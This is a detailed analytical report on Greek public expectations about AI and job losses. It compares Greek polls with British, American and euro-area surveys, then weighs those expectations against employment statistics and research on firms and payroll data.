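Pollsters could look for the bias by asking each worker how many of every 100 existing jobs in Greece AI will eliminate in the next five years, and then how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that AI will eliminate their own job in that time. Without the bias, the two averages should be about equal in a representative sample of workers. Comparing averages matters because risk is rarely spread evenly. If ten workers in 100 each faced a 42% chance of losing their job and the other 90 each faced a 2% chance, the average would be 6%, and those 90 would be right to think they were safer than average.

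## Do other surveys find the same?

Other surveys mostly find the same. Majorities in Britain and the United States also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and another Greek poll found about as many people worried about their own job as diaNEOsis did. It is much harder to say whether Greeks are more pessimistic than other people, because the result depends heavily on how pollsters word the question and which answers they offer.

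### MARC and Focus Bari

ELSEKEK, an association of companies that run vocational training centres, had the polling company MARC survey people across Greece about AI at work. It presented the results at its annual conference in November 2026. According to The Paper, one in three respondents worried about their job.

That is close to the 29% of workers in the diaNEOsis poll who feared their job would disappear within five years. If MARC surveyed about 1,000 people, sampling error alone could explain the difference. But the two polls may have measured slightly different things. Someone could worry about their job because they expect lower pay or closer monitoring, without thinking the job will disappear.

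MARC's sample size, method and exact wording are unconfirmed. Its respondents may not have been typical workers, since 82% said they used AI at work. In *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη και Ανισότητες στην Ελλάδα* ("Artificial intelligence and inequalities in Greece"), Martin Wählisch and Christos Papagiannis (2026) cite a much lower Eurostat figure for 2025, when 16.1% of people in Greece used generative AI for work. If 58% of people in Greece had jobs, as in diaNEOsis's May sample, that is about 28% of workers.

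A jump from 28% to 82% in about a year is hard to believe. Across the euro area, the share of workers using AI on the job rose from 41% in 2025 to 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). Eurostat's definition is narrower, which explains some of the gap. MARC may also have reached many office workers, or people unusually comfortable with technology.

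If it did, the true share of workers who worry about their job could be higher than one in three, because people who use AI tend to worry less. In diaNEOsis's May wave, worry about job losses in general was 17 points lower among users than among non-users. If the same gap applied to people's own jobs, MARC's one in three would mean that about 30% of users and 47% of non-users were worried. The overall share would then be 39% if only half of workers used AI at work.

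Another company, Focus Bari, published a nationwide survey in October 2026, the month of the diaNEOsis interviews. According to Adieksodos' *Focus Bari* (2026), Greeks see AI both as a tool that can improve their own career prospects and as a threat that could replace whole occupations, and quite a few consider their own job better protected than others. The percentages, sample size and wording are unconfirmed, so the survey supports the pattern in the diaNEOsis results but not their size.

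These hopes and fears are compatible. An accountant who uses AI to handle twice as many clients has better prospects, but may take some of those clients from another accountant. Focus Bari also found that people who use AI for work often do so on their own initiative, and that few get ChatGPT through an employer. That may partly explain why polls of workers show so much more use of AI than surveys of firms do.

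### Eteron's survey of 2024

The research institute Eteron commissioned an earlier poll from the company aboutpeople, which questioned 1,102 people aged 17 and over on 9–11 November 2024. They came from an online panel and filled in the questionnaire themselves. The company weighted the answers by sex, age and the result of the June 2023 election, and reports a maximum margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

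Eteron (2024) asked about the main dangers of using AI and let people choose as many as they liked:

- 63.8% chose excessive dependence on technology.
- 58.7% chose a lack of accountability and transparency in decisions made by AI.
- 58.0% chose job losses.
- 53.8% chose violations of privacy.

A clear majority already saw job losses as a main danger two years before the diaNEOsis poll, but job losses didn't stand out, as the four answers were within ten points of each other.

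Women chose job losses more often than men, by 62.5% to 53.2%, a gap too large for sampling error alone to explain. People with a household income under €1,000 a month also chose job losses more often than those with €2,500 or more, by 64.1% to 52.9%. The income gap is less certain, because with 150 people in each group its margin of error would be about 11 points, roughly the size of the gap. Age and education made little difference.

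Many people who worried about job losses did not want to slow AI down. When Eteron asked whether the state should speed up or slow down AI adoption in workplaces, 30.2% wanted it faster, 18.4% wanted it slower and 39.4% wanted neither. Even if everyone who wanted it slower had named job losses as a danger, nearly 40% of respondents named that danger and did not ask for a slowdown. They may have thought the benefits were worth the lost jobs, or that Greece would lose even more by falling behind.

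The gap between Eteron's 58% and diaNEOsis's 75% is not reliable evidence that pessimism about jobs rose by 17 points in two years. Wählisch and Papagiannis, who compare the Eteron survey with diaNEOsis's January wave, warn against treating such figures as directly comparable. The two surveys used different methods, reached different kinds of people and worded similar questions differently. The 2024 respondents were all online, so they were probably more familiar with digital technology than the general public.

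We can partly overcome this problem for AI use, because the online sample in 2024 probably contained too many AI users. That year, 38.3% of those who had heard of AI tools said they used them often or sometimes, which is 36% of the whole sample. In January 2026, diaNEOsis found that 65% had used AI, in a sample that included people reached by telephone. Including them should have lowered the figure, but it was 29 points higher. Some of the rise may be due to differences in question wording, but there was almost certainly a large real increase.

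No such argument works for job losses, because naming a danger from a list is different from predicting the balance of jobs. It is unclear how many of the people who named job losses as a danger in 2024 would also have predicted a net loss.

### Britain and the United States

The closest match to the diaNEOsis question comes from Britain. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work*, published in May 2026, reports that six in ten of the UK public think AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates. Seven in ten worry about its economic impact, and half think that impact will be worse than a normal recession. These figures come from a sample of 2,000 people. The researchers also surveyed young people, students and employers separately, according to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*.

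The gap between 75% in Greece and about 60% in Britain is too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error for the difference is a little over three points. The five months between the surveys probably don't explain much of it either, unless British opinion was changing very fast.

Another British result suggests that people readily agree with gloomy statements. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Nearly six in ten Britons agreed, almost as many as expected a net job loss of any size. The prediction is drastic and specific, but the word "could" makes it easy to accept, as does its coming from someone who builds the technology.

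American opinion looks closer to Greek opinion. Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults on 22–28 June what AI would do to the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years:

| Answer | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 64% | 71% |
| Not much difference | 14% | 10% |
| More jobs | 5% | 5% |
| Not sure | 16% | 14% |

The share expecting more jobs was equally tiny in both years. As pessimism rose, fewer people expected little difference or had no view.

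The share expecting fewer jobs rose most steeply among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). They are now as pessimistic as people aged 30 to 64, and slightly more so than those 65 and over. Young Americans, like young Greeks, are presumably among the heaviest users of AI, so this is another sign that familiarity doesn't necessarily make people more hopeful about jobs.

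### The euro area

The European Central Bank runs a monthly Consumer Expectations Survey in 11 euro area countries, including Greece. It polls around 19,000 adults online, according to The Brussels Times' *Euro area's inflation perceptions ease but growth outlook remains grim* (2026). With so many respondents, the margin of error for the whole sample is less than one percentage point.

Meyer's *AI, jobs and prices*, published by the ECB in November 2026, analyses what these consumers expect from AI, based on research with Dimitris Georgarakos and Geoff Kenny. In June, 56% of those who used AI at work said it helped them complete more work, and 47% said it improved the quality. Yet respondents were more likely to expect AI to raise their risk of losing their job over the following year than to raise their household's income or improve their job opportunities, according to Hürriyet Daily News'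 *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*.

In January, diaNEOsis found the same combination, with far more Greeks expecting AI to help productivity than to help jobs. But the ECB's question about job loss is milder than diaNEOsis's. A worker who thinks AI has raised their chance of losing their job from 2% to 3% can truthfully report a higher risk and still be almost sure of keeping the job. The percentages behind the ECB's ranking are unconfirmed, so the ranking shows which outcome more people expect but not whether a majority expects it.

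The same survey gives a reason to be careful with people's forecasts about AI. On average, respondents thought 46% of workers in their industry would be using AI in five years, according to the Greek news site iefimerida (2026). But 44% of workers said they already used it at least once a week. Either people expect almost no growth, which is unlikely given that their estimate was only 34% a year earlier, or they don't realise how many of their colleagues already use AI. People who underestimate current use may also misjudge AI's effect on employment, in either direction.

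The ECB analysis has no separate results for Greece. A European Commission survey found that fear of displacement was highest among younger, lower-income and less educated workers, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026). Eteron's results show the same income pattern but little difference between young and old. The Greek figure from the Commission's survey is unconfirmed.

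The international survey that made news in Greece is of little use as a comparison, because its identity, countries and questions are unconfirmed. Euronews covered it in September in *Fear of AI job loss outweighs AI job creation excitement, study finds* (2026). That headline doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be 40% to 35% or 80% to 10%. Comparing fear with excitement also tilts the result towards fear, because people generally feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so someone who expects AI to destroy and create equal numbers of jobs might well be more afraid than excited.

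### How the wording changes the answer

The table groups the closest questions by what they measure. The wording is paraphrased.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| diaNEOsis, October 2026 | Greek adults | Will AI eliminate more jobs than it creates? | 75% yes |
| King's College London, May 2026 | UK public | Will AI eliminate more jobs than it creates? | About 60% yes |
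| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | US adults | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs over 20 years? | 71% fewer |
| diaNEOsis, May 2026 | Greek adults who had heard of AI | How worried are you about job losses? | 74% a lot or very much |
| King's College London, May 2026 | UK public | Are you worried about AI's economic impact? | About 70% yes |
| Eteron, November 2024 | Greek adults, online | What are the main dangers of AI? | 58% named job losses |
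| diaNEOsis, October 2026 | Greek workers who had heard of AI | Do you fear your job will disappear within five years? | 29% yes |
| MARC, November 2026 | Greeks, probably workers | Do you worry about your job? | About 33% yes |

One person can consistently give very different answers to these questions. A Greek civil servant with a permanent post might expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates and worry a lot about their children's prospects, yet see no risk to their own job. They would count as a pessimist in the first six rows and an optimist in the last two.

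That is why the biggest gap in the table is between questions about jobs in general and questions about people's own jobs, rather than between countries. A journalist could report that "75% of Greeks fear for jobs" or, by adding one word, that "29% of Greeks fear for their jobs".

People can also worry about AI's economic impact without expecting a net job loss. In Britain, the share who were worried was about ten percentage points higher than the share who expected such a loss. The question about worry is broader and also covers prices, pay and inequality.

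Eteron's figure may be lower partly because of the question format. People tend to choose fewer items from a checklist than when a pollster asks about each item in turn, because they stop once they feel they have given a reasonable answer. DiaNEOsis asked directly how worried people were about job losses, so respondents couldn't skip the subject by ticking something else.

The surveys also cover different periods, which matters especially when people are asked about their own jobs. The ECB asked about the next year, diaNEOsis about five years and Pew, which asked about jobs in general, about 20. If a worker thinks they have a 3% chance of losing their job to AI in any given year, that comes to about 14% over five years and 46% over 20, so the same belief would seem more alarming in a survey that covers a longer period.

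### Are Greeks unusually pessimistic?

The first three rows of the table put Greece first, the United States a close second and Britain third, but the order depends on the answers each pollster offered. Pew let people say that AI would not make much difference or that they were not sure, and 24% chose one of those answers. It is unconfirmed whether the Greek and British questions had these options, though Metron Analysis did not offer "don't know" in May.

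If the Greek question offered fewer options than the American and British ones, a fair comparison would require us to remove the extra options from those two results and recalculate the percentages among everyone else. In the United States, 76% expected either fewer or more jobs and 71% expected fewer, so the recalculated share expecting fewer is 71/76, or 93%. For Britain, the table below assumes that people chose the extra options as often as Americans did.

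| Options in the Greek question | Greece | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "not much difference" and "not sure" | 75% | 71% | 60% |
| Only "not much difference" | 75% | 83% | 70% |
| Neither | 75% | 93% | 79% |

Of the three countries, Greece is the most pessimistic in the first row, in the middle in the second and the least pessimistic in the third. The calculation also assumes that people without a firm view would divide as everyone else does if they had to choose. If they split evenly instead, the third row would be 83% for the United States and 72% for Britain, and Greece would move to the middle.

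The available surveys don't show that Greeks are unusually pessimistic about AI and jobs. Many people in Britain and the United States also expect a net loss, and the Greek figure would be unremarkable in either country. But these are only two countries, and both are richer than Greece and have larger technology industries. Italy, Spain or Portugal would be a better comparison.

Greeks' pessimism seems to be about jobs in particular. If they are gloomier than other nationalities about the future in general, a high figure on jobs would reveal little about their view of AI. But when Eteron asked about AI's impact on the future of society, respondents split almost evenly, with 34.9% optimistic and 37.1% pessimistic. Eteron's respondents were all online, however, and answered in 2024.

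The best comparison would come from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, because it uses the same questions in every EU country. If it included a question on whether AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, with the same answer options everywhere, the Greek result could be ranked against 26 others. It could also separate pessimism about AI from general pessimism by including a question for the same people on what they expect to happen to unemployment for any reason.

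## Does the evidence on employment support the expectation?

The evidence so far does not support the expectation. Employment in Greece was still rising in October 2026, when three in four respondents expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Surveys of firms elsewhere find small effects, some positive and some negative. The most worrying evidence comes from several studies that find firms are hiring fewer young people for the kinds of work AI does well. But most of these data describe the effects of the AI of 2023 to 2025, while the expectation is about the future.

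### How AI can remove jobs and add them

AI removes jobs most directly through displacement, which doesn't require layoffs. If 10 of a company's 100 employees leave in a year and it replaces only 5, it ends the year with 95 employees without having dismissed anyone. The people who lose out are those it would have hired, who are often young and may never learn that the job would have existed.

AI can also add jobs. If it makes a product cheaper, customers may buy more of it, or spend what they save on something else. It also creates new tasks, such as building AI systems and checking their output.

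Suppose 120 translators in an industry produce 1,200 documents a month, or ten each, and AI then raises output per worker by 20%, to 12.

- If demand rises by 10%, to 1,320 documents, the industry needs 1,320/12 = 110 translators, a loss of ten jobs.
- If demand rises by 30%, to 1,560 documents, it needs 1,560/12 = 130 translators, a gain of ten jobs.

In general, the new number of jobs is the old number × (1 + growth in demand)/(1 + growth in output per worker). Here, demand has to rise by 20% to keep the number of jobs the same.

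Whether demand rises by 20% depends partly on the price. If wages are the industry's only cost and stay the same, the price of a document can fall by about 17%. If wages are half of its costs, the price can fall by only about 8%, so a 20% rise in demand is less likely. It also depends on the product. Companies might translate far more manuals if translation were cheaper, but people wouldn't file more tax returns if accountants cut their fees.

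Even a whole industry's result doesn't show the net effect on employment in the country. In the first case, customers might spend the money they save in restaurants, which would then hire more waiters. A single company's result is even weaker evidence, because a company that grows with the help of AI may be taking customers from a rival that shrinks.

### Why exposure is not a forecast

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. The translators' exposure is the same in both cases above, but the industry loses jobs in one and gains them in the other.

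The European Training Foundation's research review, *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026), warns that theoretical estimates often overstate displacement because they tend to consider only whether automation is technically possible, not whether it would be economically worthwhile or accepted by people. The review, completed in December 2025, estimates that AI's effect on total employment so far is close to zero, although occupations with a higher risk of automation grew more slowly than others.

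PACE (2026), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, cites two OECD findings. Occupations at the highest risk of automation account for 27% of employment in OECD countries on average, but employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. The two groups of occupations differ because exposure also covers augmentation, which can make a worker more valuable to an employer. The 27% is the share of employment in high-risk occupations, not a forecast of job losses.

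There is no confirmed estimate of how exposed Greek jobs are to AI, but the mix of occupations gives a rough idea. Professionals, a group that includes teachers, doctors, lawyers and engineers, make up 21.8% of people in work, or about 970,000. According to the European Training Foundation, exposure often means that AI helps people do highly skilled work like theirs, but automates less skilled work. Service and sales workers are a slightly larger group, at 23.7% or just over a million. Much of the work of waiters, hairdressers and shop assistants is physical or face to face, and today's AI can't easily take it over.

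### Employment in Greece

The occupation shares come from the labour force survey of ELSTAT, the Greek statistical authority, as reported in Skai's *ΕΛΣΤΑΤ: Μειώθηκε στο 7,7% η ανεργία το τρίτο τρίμηνο του 2026* (2026). The October figures below come from Newpost's *ΕΛΣΤΑΤ: Λιγότεροι κατά 56.842 οι άνεργοι σε έναν χρόνο* (2026).

| Measure | 2026 | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, third quarter | 7.7% | 8.2% |
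| People in work, third quarter | 4,431,980 | About 4.40 million |
| Unemployment rate, October | 7.7% | 8.9% |
| Unemployment rate at ages 15–24, October | 14.7% | 19.5% |
| People in work, October | 4,387,694 | 4,347,118 |

People giving up looking for work doesn't explain the fall in unemployment, because the number of people under 75 who were neither working nor looking for work also fell over the year to October, by 30,472. A shrinking population did help, as the employed, the unemployed and those outside the labour force together numbered about 47,000 fewer than a year earlier. But the share of them in work also rose, from 56.1% to 57.0%.

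Greece had therefore not lost jobs overall. That doesn't quite refute the claim that AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, because employment might have grown faster without AI. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to know how many jobs there would have been without it, which a national total doesn't show.

Seasonal tourism work makes a small effect on employment even harder to see. According to ELSTAT's *Labour Force Survey* for the first quarter of 2026, 4,272,151 people were employed and the unemployment rate was 10.6%. By the third quarter employment had risen by 160,000, about five times the 31,000 gained over a full year. The South Aegean, which includes Santorini, Mykonos and Rhodes, had one of the highest regional unemployment rates in winter, according to Euro2day.gr's *Unemployment rate rose to 10.6% in the first quarter of 2026*. In the third quarter its rate was 1%,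 the lowest in the country.

The season may also explain an apparent discrepancy in the official figures. Panagiotis Kakouris (2026) points out in *Βουτιά της ανεργίας το γ΄ τρίμηνο λόγω τουρισμού και... περίεργης αριθμητικής* that the monthly unemployment rates for July, August and September average 8.1%, while ELSTAT announced 7.7% for the quarter. ELSTAT normally adjusts the monthly figures for the season but not the quarterly ones, so the quarterly rate should look better in summer. For the same reason, the table's drop from 4.43 million people in work in the third quarter to 4.39 million in October isn't a sign of job losses.

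One Greek figure is consistent with AI displacing workers. The number of office clerks fell by 4% between the second and third quarters, the largest fall of any occupational group, and clerical work is among the work AI does best. But some group has the worst result every quarter, and a sample survey is less precise for one occupation than for the whole workforce. The change in the number of clerks over a full year, which would remove seasonal effects, is unconfirmed.

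### What Greek employers say

The share of Greek businesses that use AI is also unconfirmed, so it is hard to say how much effect to expect yet. Terens Quick's HuffPost Greece column *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) gives the Greek results of a survey of employers by the staffing company ManpowerGroup about the third quarter of 2026. In the survey, 53% of employers said AI tools had already improved productivity at their organisation, and 50% saw benefits from automating processes.

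In the same survey, 19% of employers expected to cut staff, but they cited economic pressure and restructuring as the reasons. Restructuring could include replacing people with AI, and employers may prefer the vaguer word. Still, far more Greek employers report productivity gains than plan any cuts. They seem to be using at least some of the time saved to increase output or improve service, or they have not cut jobs yet.

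Kleio Sgouropoulou, a professor of computer engineering at the University of West Attica, has analysed for diaNEOsis how AI could change the Greek labour market. According to Naftemporiki's *AI reshapes workplace, raising questions over algorithmic power and workers' rights*, Sgouropoulou considers skills the decisive factor in whether Greece can compete. The obstacles include an ageing and shrinking population, the digital divide and poor data infrastructure. Sgouropoulou argues that without the right policies, a large economic opportunity could become a source of social instability.

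Sgouropoulou also argues that AI's success will depend on its "social legitimacy". Workers who see AI as a way out of repetitive tasks will accept it more readily than those who see it as a threat to their livelihood. If workers resist AI because they expect to lose their jobs, Greek firms may adopt it more slowly. That would protect some jobs for a while but could lead to other job losses if foreign competitors become cheaper.

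The argument is about what the outcome depends on and includes no forecast of the number of jobs. It is part of a wider diaNEOsis study, which predicts that automation will reduce employment in occupations with highly structured, repetitive tasks and create opportunities where AI complements people's work.

### What firms in other countries report

The ECB has also studied euro area firms. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lebastard and Sondermann (2026) used a survey of about 5,300 firms from the second and fourth quarters of 2025. Two-thirds of all firms, and 60% of those with fewer than ten employees, said their employees used AI, but only a quarter of all firms invested in it.

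The two economists compared firms that used AI with firms that didn't, allowing for differences in size, age, sector, country, turnover, profitability and other characteristics. Overall, they found no significant difference in hiring and firing. Firms that used AI heavily were about 4% more likely to be hiring, and firms that invested in AI nearly 2% more likely. Small firms accounted for the positive effect, while large firms showed none.

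Firms that used AI for research and innovation tended to grow, while those that used it to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more. But only 15% of firms using AI gave reducing labour costs as one of their reasons.

This is some evidence against net job loss, though not strong evidence. The 4% refers to the chance that a firm is growing, not the number of jobs, so a bakery that hires one assistant counts as much as a bank that hires 500. The survey also compares firms at one point in time, and firms that are already expanding may be more willing to try AI. Controlling for turnover and profits removes only part of that problem.

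S&P Global's survey points slightly the other way. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports answers from private-sector firms around the world, collected by November 2025. The percentage of firms that had added jobs because of AI, minus the percentage that had cut them, was −5 points for the past year, compared with zero the year before.

For example, if 8% of firms had added jobs because of AI and 13% had cut them, the balance would be −5. This would not mean that employment fell by 5%, because the balance ignores how many jobs each firm added or cut, and most firms may have reported no change. The results varied by country, from −6 in the United Kingdom and −2 in Germany to +9 in Italy. Of these countries, Italy is probably the most useful comparison for Greece, because it also has many small firms and a large tourism industry.

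S&P Global also asked which jobs were disappearing and which were new. Administrative work made up 23% of the roles that AI had made redundant, ahead of customer service and production at 11% each. AI research and product development made up 19% of the new roles, and data analytics 16%. Few office clerks could move straight into those jobs, so many people could lose their livelihood even if there were as many new jobs as lost ones.

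Employers don't always know or admit why their workforce shrank, and blaming AI may make a company sound more modern than blaming weak sales. Of the roughly 1,200 large listed companies in one S&P index, 83% had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. De Lima and colleagues conclude that AI can't be the only cause of such widespread cuts.

The newest large survey comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its 2026 surveys covered more than 8,000 employers and more than 22,000 workers in 13 countries, including Italy and Spain but not Greece. In two of the countries, it surveyed only workers. The summary of the OECD's December brief on the surveys, *The employment impact of AI*, reports no widespread displacement but a larger risk for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and people at large employers.

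Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026) reports that 39% of employers that used AI had increased their staff over the past year and 11% had reduced it. Among other employers, almost the same share, 12%, had reduced their staff. The 39% is hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for employers that didn't use AI, because firms grow for many reasons.

Among firms that linked their cuts to AI, 38% had only frozen hiring, 28% had only laid people off and 31% had done both. Forty-seven percent said the cuts had hit early-career staff harder than experienced staff.

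Among workers surveyed by the OECD, 8% knew of AI-related cuts at their employer, but 16% seriously feared losing their own job to AI within a year. That fear may be reasonable, since people can see a risk coming before it reaches their workplace. In the diaNEOsis poll, 29% feared for their job, but over five years rather than one.

### Young workers and payroll data

Payroll records count actual workers month by month, so they can show things that surveys of employers miss. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), compares workers of different ages in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. It uses records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States.

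Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other occupations, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. The declines were mostly in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it. Pay changed much less than employment.

The 16% is the decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, so the actual fall may be different. If their employment had risen by 5% in the less exposed occupations, for example, it would have fallen by about 12% in the exposed ones. The figure also covers only workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. If that age group made up 8% of the workforce and a third of them worked in those occupations, a 16% fall would be about 0.4% of total employment.

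Something other than AI might explain the result, since generative AI spread just as American interest rates rose and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the result held when they left out technology firms. They also controlled for shocks to each firm, so that a company in trouble wouldn't distort the comparison. This control accounts for shocks that affect all of a firm's jobs equally, but not for those that affect some jobs more than others. For example, a firm short of money might stop hiring junior analysts while it still needs drivers.

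Another weakness is that an occupation's exposure doesn't show whether a particular employer used AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) avoids this problem by matching an official survey of firms' technology use to monthly records of every wage payment in Denmark. It identifies firms that first used AI in 2023 and compares each firm's employment with its previous trend.

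After two years, employment at the adopters had fallen 6% further below its previous trend than employment at non-adopters. By late 2025 the gap was 11%. It came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and was much larger in AI-exposed occupations, where employment was 25% below trend, than in others, where it was 7% below.

If a firm would otherwise have grown from 50 employees to 60, an 11% gap would leave it with about 53. The firm would still have grown, and it could have done so without any of the original 50 losing their jobs.

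In the Danish study, AI-exposed industries lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the loss to firms adopting AI. This is the best argument against blaming AI for everything that happens in exposed occupations. The effect of AI adoption on total Danish employment was too small to detect.

The evidence from France is similar. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily do or assist with. Fewer contracts are also ending, which partly offsets the drop in hiring. Total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

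In Ireland, entry-level hiring has fallen by 16% in sectors where AI augments work, according to The Irish Times' *Entry-level hiring in AI-augmented sectors drops by 16%* (2026). The match with the American 16% is a coincidence. The Irish figure covers only new hires, a fraction of the people in work, so it implies a much smaller fall in employment.

There is no known comparable payroll study of Greece. The unemployment rate among Greeks aged 15 to 24 fell by almost five percentage points in the year to October, which makes a broad collapse in jobs for young people unlikely. The fall doesn't rule out the pattern found elsewhere, because a law graduate who can't find a junior post and works in a hotel counts as employed.

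### Small firms

What happens in small firms matters a great deal in Greece, where most businesses are very small and about 760,000 people, 17.1% of those in work, are self-employed without staff. They have no employer to lay them off, but they can lose customers to AI and may then earn less for years without appearing in the unemployment figures.

The studies disagree about small firms. In the ECB's data, small firms were the ones adding staff. S&P Global found the same in firms' plans for the coming year, with a balance of +3 for small firms and −13 for large ones. In Denmark, however, the whole decline came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff.

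The Danish study deserves more weight as a measure of what has happened, because it tracks actual jobs for up to three years instead of asking managers whether they are hiring. But it covers only one country, and the firms that adopted AI in 2023 were early adopters. A firm that had just grown unusually fast might also have slowed down without AI, so its earlier growth would be a poor guide to what would have happened otherwise.

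An effect as large as the Danish one could easily go unnoticed in Greek statistics. Suppose that small firms using AI employed 10% of Greek workers and that employment at those firms was 11% below its previous path. If no other firm hired the people they didn't, Greece would have about 49,000 fewer jobs than otherwise. Spread over two or three years, that is roughly 20,000 a year, and total employment could still have risen.

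Many small firms don't use generative AI yet. According to the OECD, half of the small and medium-sized firms that don't use it give a lack of skills as a barrier. That may delay both the gains and the losses from AI in Greece.

### Forecasts

Apart from the hiring plans of small and large firms, the evidence so far covers what has already happened. Two more sources help with forecasts. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and compares their answers with employees' expectations. RTÉ's *AI may be creating instead of destroying jobs for now* reports a survey by the German research institute Ifo.

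| Source | Whose forecast | Period | Expected effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Lima and colleagues | Firms worldwide | 1 year | Balance of −2 points |
| Kommersant, on the OECD survey | Employers using AI | 1 year | 71% expect no effect on staff numbers |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives | 3 years | 0.7% fewer jobs at their firms |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Employees | 3 years | 0.5% more jobs at their firms |
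| RTÉ, on the Ifo survey | German firms | 5 years | Over a quarter expect job cuts |

As in the translation example, the executives expect AI to raise productivity more than output, by 1.4% compared with 0.8%, so they would need slightly fewer people. If Greek employment fell by 0.7%, that would be about 31,000 jobs, as many as the country added over the past year. Nine in ten of the same executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the previous three years.

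Their employees were more optimistic, even though many people in Greece, Britain and the United States expect net job loss. But the employees were asked about their own firms. The same difference between general and personal expectations appears in the Greek poll.

At least one of firms' forecasts about AI and jobs has been too pessimistic. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, 14% said it had. Cuts may have come more slowly than managers planned, or managers may have overestimated what they could do with AI in 12 months.

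### Why the next few years could be different

AI is improving too fast for past employment data to be a good guide to 2030. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in a widely used programming test in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. The systems of late 2026 are far more capable still. A firm that adopted AI in 2023 was using systems that now look primitive, so its hiring since then can't show what today's AI will do to jobs, let alone the AI of 2030.

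The data also lag behind the technology because firms need time to change how they work. De Lima and colleagues found that only 37% of AI projects from the past year were in use and delivering value. In Denmark the gap nearly doubled as firms had more time to adjust and the tools improved. If that continued, effects too small to see in national figures today could become obvious within a few years.

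More capable AI also makes it harder for demand to keep up with productivity. If output per worker triples, demand has to triple just to preserve the jobs. That may happen for software, since people would buy much more of it if it were cheaper, but it is hard to imagine for payroll or bookkeeping.

The best reason to expect net job loss is that AI might learn new tasks as quickly as employers invent them. When earlier machines took over some work, people moved to new tasks that the machines couldn't do. With AI, there may be less for people to move to, in which case past recoveries from automation would be weak evidence that employment would recover again.

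None of this makes net job loss certain. An AI that can do a task may still be more expensive than a person, unable to take legal responsibility for the work, or unacceptable to customers. Only 22% of the AI projects in S&P Global's research aimed to work without human intervention. If AI does nine-tenths of a job, the last tenth can still require a person, and that person may become more valuable. If AI makes goods and services cheaper, people will also have more money to spend on things they prefer to get from other people.

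For Greece, those things include holidays. If AI makes German and British households richer, they may visit more often, and Greek hotels and restaurants would hire more people. If it puts many German and British office workers out of a job, Greece could lose tourism jobs that AI could never have done. An estimate of how exposed Greek occupations are to AI would not include either effect.

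## Are Greek workers prepared, and what is being done?

Fewer than one in four Greek workers said in October 2026 that they were very or extremely ready for changes in their work, according to Cretalive. The EU has rules for employers that use AI to hire or manage staff, but most of those rules don't apply until December 2027, and none cover jobs lost because AI does the work.

### How ready workers feel

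The exact percentage is unconfirmed, as are any differences by age, education or occupation. It appears to be a percentage of workers, who probably made up about 640 of the sample. That would give a margin of error of a little over three points, so those who felt very ready were clearly a minority.

The other three-quarters didn't necessarily feel unready. They would include anyone who felt "fairly" ready, and many may have chosen a middle option if the question had one. The answers also measure how ready people feel, which may differ from how ready they are. A programmer who follows AI closely may be less confident than a colleague who has only asked a chatbot for recipes, because the programmer knows how quickly the work is changing.

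Still, far more workers use AI than feel very ready for what it will change. The newspaper Efsyn (2026), in *Πόσο έχει διεισδύσει η ΑΙ στην εργασία* ("How far AI has penetrated work"), reports that 88% of workers in the October wave used AI. Even if every worker who felt very ready was a user, 63% of workers used AI without feeling very ready. By the same calculation, at least a third of workers expected AI to take over some of their duties and did not feel very ready.

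Among Greek workers who know of AI, 13% feared that their position would be obsolete within a year, and 29% within five years. Thirteen percent of everyone in work in Greece would be more than half a million people. That gives an idea of how many might want help soon, though it doesn't predict how many jobs will become obsolete.

### Learning without the employer

Most workers who use AI already use it in their jobs. Efsyn reports that 61% of workers use it both at work and privately and another 12% only at work, for a total of 73%. If those figures are shares of AI users rather than all workers, the total is 64% of workers. Both totals are higher than the January results implied, which makes MARC's 82% less surprising.

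The most common use by far was research and documentation, at 82%. Between 37% and 47% used AI for each of several other purposes: editing and translating text, analysing data, getting advice, generating ideas and automating routine administration. Another use was making images or video, at 24%.

Nearly three-quarters used only free software. Efsyn blames employers for not covering the cost and adds that just 7% reported paid use, though it is unclear whether the workers or their employers paid. The criticism fits Focus Bari's finding that few people get ChatGPT through an employer. Free personal accounts are less capable, and they can be a risk for employers, who may not know which customer data staff have typed into them.

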